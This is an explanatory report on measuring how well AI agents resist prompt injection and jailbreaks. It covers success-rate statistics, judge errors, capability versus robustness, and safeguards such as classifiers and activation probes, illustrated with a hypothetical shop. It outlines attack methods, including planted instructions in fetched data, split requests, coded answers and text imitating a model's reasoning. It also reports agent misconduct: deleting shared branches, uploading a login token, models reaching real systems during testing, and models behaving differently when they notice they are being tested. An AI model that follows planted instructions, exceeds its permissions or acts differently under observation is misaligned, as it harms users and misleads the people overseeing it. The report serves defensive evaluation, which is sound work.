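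The shop should also look at its worst scenario, because a customer who finds it will keep going back to it. The failure rate measured there is easy to misread. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1% in each of 40 scenarios, and the shop runs each one 20 times. There is about an even chance that at least one scenario will show two or more failures, an apparent rate of 10% or higher. The shop would then spend a week trying to fix a scenario where the agent is no more likely to fail than in the other 39.

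The remedy is to run the worst-looking scenarios again with fresh attempts and report only the second result. The same goes for individual attacks, because a list of successful attacks contains more than its share of lucky ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. But the shop shouldn't discard an attack just because it failed on the rerun, since a thief whose attack works one time in five can succeed by retrying for a few more minutes.

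### What goes in the denominator

Participants in the 2026 contest made 271,588 attempts and, after looking at the agents' responses, sent 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those sent for judging. The higher figure depends as much on how well participants could tell which attempts had worked as on the agents themselves. Dziemian and colleagues base their headline rates on all attempts.

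They also counted identical attacks on the same model and scenario only once. This makes sense when the aim is to collect different attacks, but a real attacker would keep using a method that worked and would succeed far more than 3.2% of the time.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* offers a similar choice of measures for the 2025 contest. Attacks succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of sessions, and they produced 100% of the target behaviours in every model. All three figures are correct, but a developer who wanted to reassure people could quote the first, while a security software vendor would probably prefer the last.

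Comparisons of attack rates often mix one-try figures with best-of-many figures. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to claiming that a new drug is better just because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. They argue that a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which depends on the threat model, and that two rates are comparable only if those quantities are. Larger samples don't make the rates comparable if one test measured success within one try and the other within 50.

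Differences in budget can even reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rewording a request with one that wraps it in a story. On one open model, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When both were limited to five, rewording trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced how many separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

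### What zero successes prove

In the browser test for Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the strongest safeguards were on, but the true rate could still be above zero. The 3/n rule for staff requests also applies to scenarios, and 3/129 gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3%. If more than 2.3% of such scenarios were breakable, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance that no attack succeeded in a test of this size.

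The attackers made ten attempts at each scenario, 1,290 in all, but this doesn't justify a bound of 3/1,290, or 0.23%, because ten attempts at one scenario provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. For example, a tester could attack agent B's 99 sound scenarios any number of times without learning how it handles lost parcels.

A result of zero successful attacks is hardly distinguishable from a result of one, though it sounds much better. With the same safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios, and the upper bound on that rate is 3.6%.

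The 2.3% bound accounts only for chance in which scenarios were included in the test, and a better attacker could quickly make it irrelevant. Applying it to future attacks means assuming that the scenarios will resemble the 129 that Anthropic selected, that attackers will be about as good as the professional red-teamers who wrote the test attacks, and that they will stop after ten tries.

The number of tries is especially important to check, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when the request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, once each, and none succeeded. They then sent each unchanged request 100 times, and a judge model scored at least one attempt as a success for half of the requests. Zero successes in the first 50 attempts was compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt, and even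 a much lower rate adds up over 100 tries.

Some standard methods of estimating uncertainty fail when there are no successes. The usual margin of error is about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of data points, so an observed rate of zero gets a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), when n is below a few hundred. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results by computer, doesn't help because every resample also contains no successes.

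Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of simple questions, when several models solved all 136 groups of questions at least once. They switched to the Wilson interval, which gave a range of 97.3% to 100%. For the browser test, the same method would put the upper limit at 2.9% instead of 2.3%, because it allows for error in both directions. Either limit is acceptable if the developer says which method produced it.

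### How many scenarios, and how many attempts at each

By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300 different scenarios without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%. Comparing two agents takes even more: roughly 2,300 independent scenarios for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 1%. Few developers have nearly that many, so small differences between published rates usually mean nothing.

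In the coding tests of Opus 5, Shade broke 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%, with a wide 95% interval of about 20% to 48%. With extended reasoning off, Shade broke eight of the 40, but a difference of five scenarios could easily be chance.

More attempts at the same scenarios help less than they appear to, because attempts at one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians express this with the design effect,

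1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts they are worth. Suppose ρ is 0.1 in a test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The design effect is 20.9, and the 8,000 attempts are worth about 380.

Using real results, Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that scores on 100 mathematics problems, each made from a different template, typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the scores varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

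In coding tasks drawn from the same software projects, ρ was much smaller, around 0.03, so a developer has to measure it rather than reuse a value from other tasks. Qiu found that results from about ten earlier systems on the same coding benchmark were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. With the mathematics problems, widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect largely corrected them for one-try scores, but not for success within 16 tries, where in the worst case the widened interval contained the true value only 76% of the time. None of these tests involved attackers, so the figures won't apply to attack tests, but attempts at one attack scenario also tend to succeed or fail together.

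Attempts are also clustered by attacker, because one person's attempts resemble each other. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on agents with ordinary software tools succeeded 4.82% of the time, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would be about right for tens of thousands of independent attempts, but these attempts came from at most 18 scenarios, and a few skilled people wrote a large share of the successful ones. With different scenarios, or without the best three participants, the rate could have been well outside the interval.

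With a fixed budget, the shop should usually test more scenarios rather than make more attempts at each, as long as it can still measure success within the k attempts that its threat model requires. If it has the budget for 5,000 runs and needs k = 50, it can test 100 scenarios. These should differ in more than the customer's name.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these calculations assume that each recorded success was real. A program that checks the refund ledger will rarely be wrong about this, but many tests use less reliable methods, such as having a language model read the agent's reply, or something cruder.

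Nguyen and colleagues used several automatic judges to score the same eight attacks on three models. One judge counted any response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By this standard, translating requests into less common languages was the most successful attack, at 96.0%. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that checked whether the response gave specific, convincing help. The researchers looked at the 50 selected responses from one of the models and found that in 31 of them the model had just translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any help.

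Repeated attempts magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success for 1% of harmless responses. Over 100 attempts at a scenario in which the agent resists every attack, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, by the same formula as before. A perfectly robust agent would then appear to fail in most of its scenarios. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 unchanged requests, the refusal-phrase judge found a success for every request, twice as many as the judge model. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant, so even the lower figure may be too high.

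False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If 0.5% of attacks succeed and the judge catches all of them, but also marks 1% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.5% and two thirds of the reported successes will be false. The developer can correct this easily, because there are few reported successes and a person can read them all. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of attempts correctly marked as failures. A person should read a random sample of the attempts marked as failures, and the tester should plant some known successes to see whether the judge catches them.

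Developers use different methods to judge whether an attack succeeded. For the Opus 4.5 browser test, Anthropic used a small language model as the judge, and said that it might raise false alarms but missed almost nothing. In a safety test, false alarms are better than missed attacks. By the time of the Opus 5 card, a program in the test environment did the checking. In the 2026 contest, a model judged whether each reply concealed the attack by scoring it from 0 to 10 on several criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on all of them. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the success rates, but in most scenarios a program also checked for the harmful action, which limited the effect.

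### Consistency when nobody is attacking

An agent can also be unreliable with honest customers, and a one-try average hides this in the same way. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photo. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group repeats the same task with different wording or details. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models.

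The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four runs each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter measure also widened the gaps between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

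Here, unequal difficulty raises the model's score. If Astra's errors were spread evenly, a 97.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Running the agent again, or taking a majority vote over several runs, can help with occasional errors but not with questions it always fails.

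Small changes in wording or detail had a surprisingly large effect. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four questions produced any failures, they usually came from only one question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, but hardly any failed the other three versions. A tester who used only one of those three would have passed nearly every model.

The researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, most wrong answers came from misreading an image, and the models had no tools, so these rates do not estimate everyday error. Groups without images were easier, and the top nine models got between 83% and 97% of them entirely right.

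The method is the useful part for the shop. Its staff could take 50 routine jobs, such as changing a delivery address, write each in four ways, and run every version several times. An agent might change the address correctly for 98% of customers but fail for the 2% who write the postcode first. The average would not reveal that pattern, but comparing the versions could, and the shop could then fix the problem before release.

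## Checking whether a more capable model is also more robust

Project Vend gives some reason to doubt that a more capable model will be harder to fool. Its newer models ran the shop better but still accepted forged meeting minutes. That was one agent in one newsroom, so the question is worth testing across many models before a developer whose agent does badly on these measures decides to wait for the next model.

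### Drawing the chart

The basic test is to plot each model as a point on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the model's capability score from a test with no attackers, and the vertical axis shows the share of attacks that succeed against it. Every model has to face the same attacks, with the same number of tries and the same safeguards. If more capable models are also more robust, the points slope downwards to the right.

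Fitting one line to all the models can mislead, because developers train their models differently. Suppose developer A has two models that score 70 and 80 on capability, and attacks on them succeed 2% and 1% of the time. Developer B's two models score 80 and 90, with attack success rates of 8% and 6%. Each developer's more capable model is also more robust, but across all four models the correlation between capability and attack success is about +0.5, which would suggest that more capable models are easier to attack. The tester should also compare models within one developer's family, models of similar capability from different developers, and successive generations from the same developer.

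A model that is too weak to complete a refund will look robust, because no attacker can get a refund out of it. The tester can check for this by asking each model to do the same action as a legitimate task, and leaving out the scenarios where the model fails.

### What the two competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports limited correlation between robustness and a model's size, capability or computing time per answer. On the chart from the 2025 competition, models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but some pairs of models didn't fit the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

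For the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues compared 13 models' GPQA scores with their attack success rates and found a correlation of r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). An r of −1 would mean that attack success falls in a straight line as capability rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.31 gives about 0.1, so capability accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in attack success. A p-value of 0.3 means that if the two were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

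This result doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to +0.29, which covers both a strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust and a mild tendency for them to be less robust. If the true correlation were −0.31, a study of 13 models would detect it only about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 80 models, and 80 unrelated frontier models would be hard to find. The 13 models came from only nine developers, so they provide less information than 13 independent models would.

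The comparison across developers is more informative than the slope. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Part of that gap arises because Kimi could not read images and so skipped the computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded most often (16.2%). Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest rate of any model, but by a much smaller margin. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

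### Within families and across generations

Among Anthropic's models, the 2026 competition results support the theory that more capable models are more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 (the most capable of the three), 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 (the smallest).

The order is probably real, but these rates exaggerate the gaps. The contest counted only harmful actions that the model's reply hid, and Opus 4.5 hid them less often than the others. If all harmful actions count, hidden or not, the rates are roughly 2.1% for Opus, 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku. Haiku also ran with extended thinking on, which means it wrote out reasoning before acting, while the other two ran with it off.

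Other tests of the same families give a different order. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on the models without safeguards succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. For the next versions, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives browser figures without safeguards of 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 80.41% for the larger Opus 4.6.

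New generations have an equally mixed record. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same 13.8% rate in the earlier browser test. On the Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT 5.6 Sol. The rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Google's models improved more. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because the collection included up to 369 attacks that participants had written against the older one. But even if all of those had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so would about 36% of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro therefore did resist these attacks better, though nobody in the contest had tried to write attacks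 for it.

### Four models, four different orders

The Opus 5 system card allows a closer comparison, because Anthropic ran four of its models on the same four tests. All figures below are for models with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. The first column gives an attacker's chance of success within 15 tries, and the others give the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
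|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Going by Anthropic's descriptions, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are the most capable of the four models, and Sonnet 5 is the least. The Gray Swan benchmark results fit the theory that more capable models are more robust, since Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did best and Sonnet 5 did worst. In the browser, however, Sonnet 5 did best by a wide margin, and attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. At least one attack worked in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios against Mythos 5, compared with nine against Sonnet 5.

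Choosing Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its benchmark result would have been a bad mistake, at least if the agent ran without safeguards. The clothes shop should choose a model by testing candidates with attacks on the channels its own agent will read. Sonnet 5's lead in coding also held later, when the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 far more often than against Sonnet 5.

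The browser results track release date more closely than capability. About 30% of attacks succeeded against each of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which came out in May and early June 2026. Fewer than 4% succeeded against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which came out on June 30 and July 24. Anthropic may have improved its training against browser attacks between the two pairs of releases.

Mythos Preview, from April, is an exception, because an attack succeeded against it in only one of 148 browser scenarios. Those scenarios came from an earlier set, whose attacks may have been easier for this class of model to resist. Running Mythos Preview on the newer 129 scenarios would show whether Mythos 5 is less robust.

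### Does extended thinking help?

Extended thinking raises a model's capability on many tasks without changing the model, so comparing results with it on and off is a cleaner test than comparing two models. The results below come from the Opus 5 card and are also without safeguards.

| Model and test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
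| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |

With thinking on, coding attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often, while browser attacks succeeded nearly twice as often. Neither change is probably due to chance. In coding, the attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking on and 38 with it off. In the browser, it broke 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and 60 with it off. For Opus 5, the differences are small enough to ignore.

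Other evidence is just as mixed. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off.

It isn't clear why the effect reverses. Reasoning can help a model identify that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, but it can also lead the model to justify following that instruction. The attacks may also work better against whichever setting, thinking on or off, the attackers practised on. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning was the most successful of 27 kinds of attack in the 2026 competition, working in 4.3% of attempts. Most of those models had thinking off, so models with thinking on might be more or less vulnerable to it.

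The shop should test its agent with thinking on and off for each route an attack could take, because a setting that protects the agent when it reads code could make it more vulnerable when it reads web pages.

### Four possible explanations

Developers can train a model specifically to ignore planted instructions, and the differences between equally capable models suggest that this matters a great deal. Such training does not always work well. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded notably more often against Meta's SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained for this purpose, than against the Claude and GPT models. A developer could measure the effect of the training by attacking copies of the model saved just before and just after it. If robustness rises sharply while capability stays the same, the training caused the improvement.

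Training a model to follow instructions well may also make it better at following an attacker's. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, shows a pattern of this kind. In Anthropic's agent tests without the production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Yet it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. Helpfulness may therefore weaken a model's resistance to malicious users more than its resistance to text planted by outsiders. A direct test would train copies of one model with more or less practice at following instructions, keep the rest of the training the same, and attack each copy through both user requests and planted text.

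A more capable model may be better at spotting a forged document or an instruction that doesn't belong in a delivery note. The tester can measure this ability separately by showing the model the same text and asking whether it contains an attack. If the model recognises the attack but still follows it, as the newsroom's agents did, greater capability won't be enough to make it robust.

A model may also resist an attack because it recognises that it is being tested, rather than because it spots the trick. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of models' internal activity by Anthropic. Awareness of being tested appeared to affect one of the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit covered general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains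 that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse. But if newer models resist attacks partly because the scenarios look staged, their robustness will seem to grow with capability but prove weaker in a real shop. Testing attacks in realistic settings would help to separate real robustness from the effect of recognising a test.

Capable agents tend to get more tools and more freedom, which gives attackers more ways to attack them. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through the screen with thinking on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Capability can't explain the difference because the model was the same, but the tools, tasks and attacks all differed. A cleaner test would keep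 the model and the attack fixed and add one tool at a time.

Targeted training is the best supported of the four explanations because it accounts for both the gaps between developers and the sudden improvements between releases. The other three could also contribute, but published results rarely isolate their effects.

### The newest models

Opus 5.5 fits the optimistic theory that more capable models are also more robust, at least against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it works at about the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. This is still only one more data point, from one generation of one developer's models.

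Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, also count as only one data point. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Any difference in how well they resist an attack would therefore reflect the safeguards, not capability.

Comparing Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 requires results from the same attacks. Developers' safety documents have been a poor source of such results. VentureBeat compared the documents available by June 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI reported only the connectors score, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models.

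Joint benchmarks come closer to a fair comparison, but still need checking. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without added safeguards, while other developers' models ran in their public versions, which may have included added safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks, so its result was not comparable with the rest. A single developer's figures can also stop being comparable between releases. Anthropic's browser test had 148 scenarios for Mythos Preview, 129 for Opus 5 and 110 for Fable 5.1.

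When a new model arrives, the shop can run it alongside the old one with the same tools, instructions and attacks. The shop should then have its attackers spend equal time writing new attacks against each model.

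## Testing jailbreak classifiers and injection probes

Developers can surround an agent with safeguards that stop an attack even after it has fooled the model, and these can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Switching to Opus 5 cut that to 11, while adding the strongest safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut it to one.

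### What each safeguard reads

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that a parcel never arrived. The agent reads the message, fetches the courier's delivery note and requests a refund from the payment system. A jailbreak classifier checks the customer's message and the agent's reply, an injection probe checks the delivery note, and an action classifier checks the refund request.

| | Jailbreak classifier | Injection probe | Action classifier |
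|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | What users ask and the model answers | Web pages, emails and other data the agent fetches | The action the agent is about to take |
| Looks for | Forbidden content | Planted instructions | Actions that break written rules |
| When triggered | Refuses, cuts off the reply or hands the request to a weaker model | Flags the text before the agent acts on it | Blocks the action |
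| Cannot see | Lies that involve no forbidden content | Tricks by the user, and false data that contains no instruction | Whether the reason for an ordinary-looking action is true |

A jailbreak classifier is typically a language model trained to score text for forbidden content. It can recognise a question about chemical weapons in many disguises, but a customer's complaint about a parcel contains nothing forbidden, and the text doesn't show whether the complaint is true.

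A probe is usually a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes to detect dangerous questions about weapons. They ran labelled conversations through a model and fitted weights that turn its activations into a score. A developer can train an injection probe in the same way, using fetched text with and without planted instructions. Because the model already computes its activations, a probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

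The probe should flag a delivery note that contains a hidden instruction to redirect refunds. But a note that falsely records the parcel as lost contains no instruction for the probe to detect. The probe may also flag honest notes, because "leave with the neighbour" is an instruction too, though meant for the courier.

Anthropic built an action classifier that works alongside the injection probes in auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had logged cases of agents deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database. These were the agents' own errors, so the classifier has to catch mistakes as well as attacks.

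The classifier is a language model that checks each action against written rules, which customers can edit. According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog, the rules define which systems count as internal, list more than 20 kinds of action to block, and allow some exceptions. In the clothes shop, such a classifier could block a refund to a card that did not pay for the order. But it would have no basis for blocking a $40 refund for a parcel that had arrived, because the request would look the same as an honest one.

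Published results apply only to agents with the same safeguards switched on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but companies using the model through Anthropic's API still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes the best-documented jailbreak classifiers, which researchers at Anthropic trained from written rules. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that listed forbidden kinds of content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for every category. Other programs translated and paraphrased these, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and generated new attacks. The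 researchers used the results to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 actively participated. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

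But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was far from usable. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could have been chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

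A public demonstration in February 2025 tested a different version from the prototype, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

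The two exercises took similar amounts of effort but had opposite results. The prototype's extreme caution may explain the difference, though the demonstration also had different participants and gave them quick automatic grading, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have responded to the attacks. A developer should not cite the prototype's clean result as evidence about the version customers get.

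The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, when a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's choice makes sense for weapons, because a novice would need reliable help with many steps, but it would be wrong for the clothes shop, where a single improper refund is a loss.

The bounty also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points for their length. Testers should therefore attack the finished product and read the successful attempts themselves.

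### The 2026 successor

By January 2026, Anthropic had found two kinds of attack that got past the original design. One splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other gets the model to answer in a code that makes sense only to someone who has read the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final system, a probe does the screening, and its score also counts towards the final decision.

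The table shows how each design did in bug bounties. A high-risk attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Costs are relative to the older design.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
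| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs roughly 1% as much as running the model. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused without blocking anything. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% from 2025, but the drop is about a third when compared with the older design in the table.

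The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. If the final system were as easy to break as the older design, bounties of these sizes would still produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The bounties also differed in their questions and rewards.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty does little to prove that none exists. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Participants testing the final system also found none in an estimated 1,736 hours.

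### The same attacks with safeguards off and on

Testers measure what a safeguard adds by running the same attacks on the same agent with and without it. The Opus 5 system card includes several such pairs of results. The table shows the pairs for models with extended thinking on, plus a result for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reports from an earlier card.

| Model and test | Safeguard | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
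|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | Probes | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | Probes and action classifier | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, browser | Probes and action classifier | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Safeguards | 78.6% | 57.1% |

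The probes helped Opus 5 a good deal in coding, where the share of successful attempts also fell, from 0.56% to 0.18%. They did almost nothing for Mythos 5, whose rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%. The number of scenarios broken for Mythos 5 rose from eight to 11, probably by chance, since a few lucky attempts can break extra scenarios even if the overall rate falls slightly. Developers can't assume that a probe that protects one model will protect another.

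Computer use is the weakest area. Attackers had 200 tries at each computer-use scenario. The Opus 5 test had 14 scenarios, and if the Opus 4.6 test did too, its percentages mean that attackers broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. The safeguards would then have prevented attacks from succeeding in three scenarios, but an attacker with enough tries could still break more than half.

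The browser results are much better, but the attackers had only ten tries per scenario there, and zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic tested the action classifier only in the browser, and always together with the probes, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The clothes shop should run the same attacks with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. It should also record whether the probe flagged attacks that the model resisted anyway, because the next attack might fool the model.

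The version of a safeguard matters as much as whether it is on. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer told only that the browser agent "has safeguards" could have been getting almost no added protection.

These are all Anthropic's own tests. The closest to an outside check is one Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which kept its 72 scenarios of planted instructions secret from the company. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. He writes that he "would love to believe" Anthropic has solved the problem. A stronger test would let skilled attackers practise against auto mode itself for several weeks.

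Tests run without safeguards need a sealed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models the company was testing without cybersecurity safeguards got into real computer systems. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had given them internet access.

### False positives when attacks are rare

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers, even a small false positive rate blocks many of them.

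Anthropic's action classifier shows this trade-off in practice. It has two stages, and the second reviews what the first flags. According to gu-log, the first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false positives fall to 0.4%, but misses rise to 17%. Suppose the clothes shop's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, ten of them dangerous, and the same rates apply.

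| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of blocked actions that were dangerous | 0.1% | 2% |

Even with both stages, 98% of the blocked actions would be harmless. Staff who review these alarms will soon expect every one to be false, and may approve a real attack.

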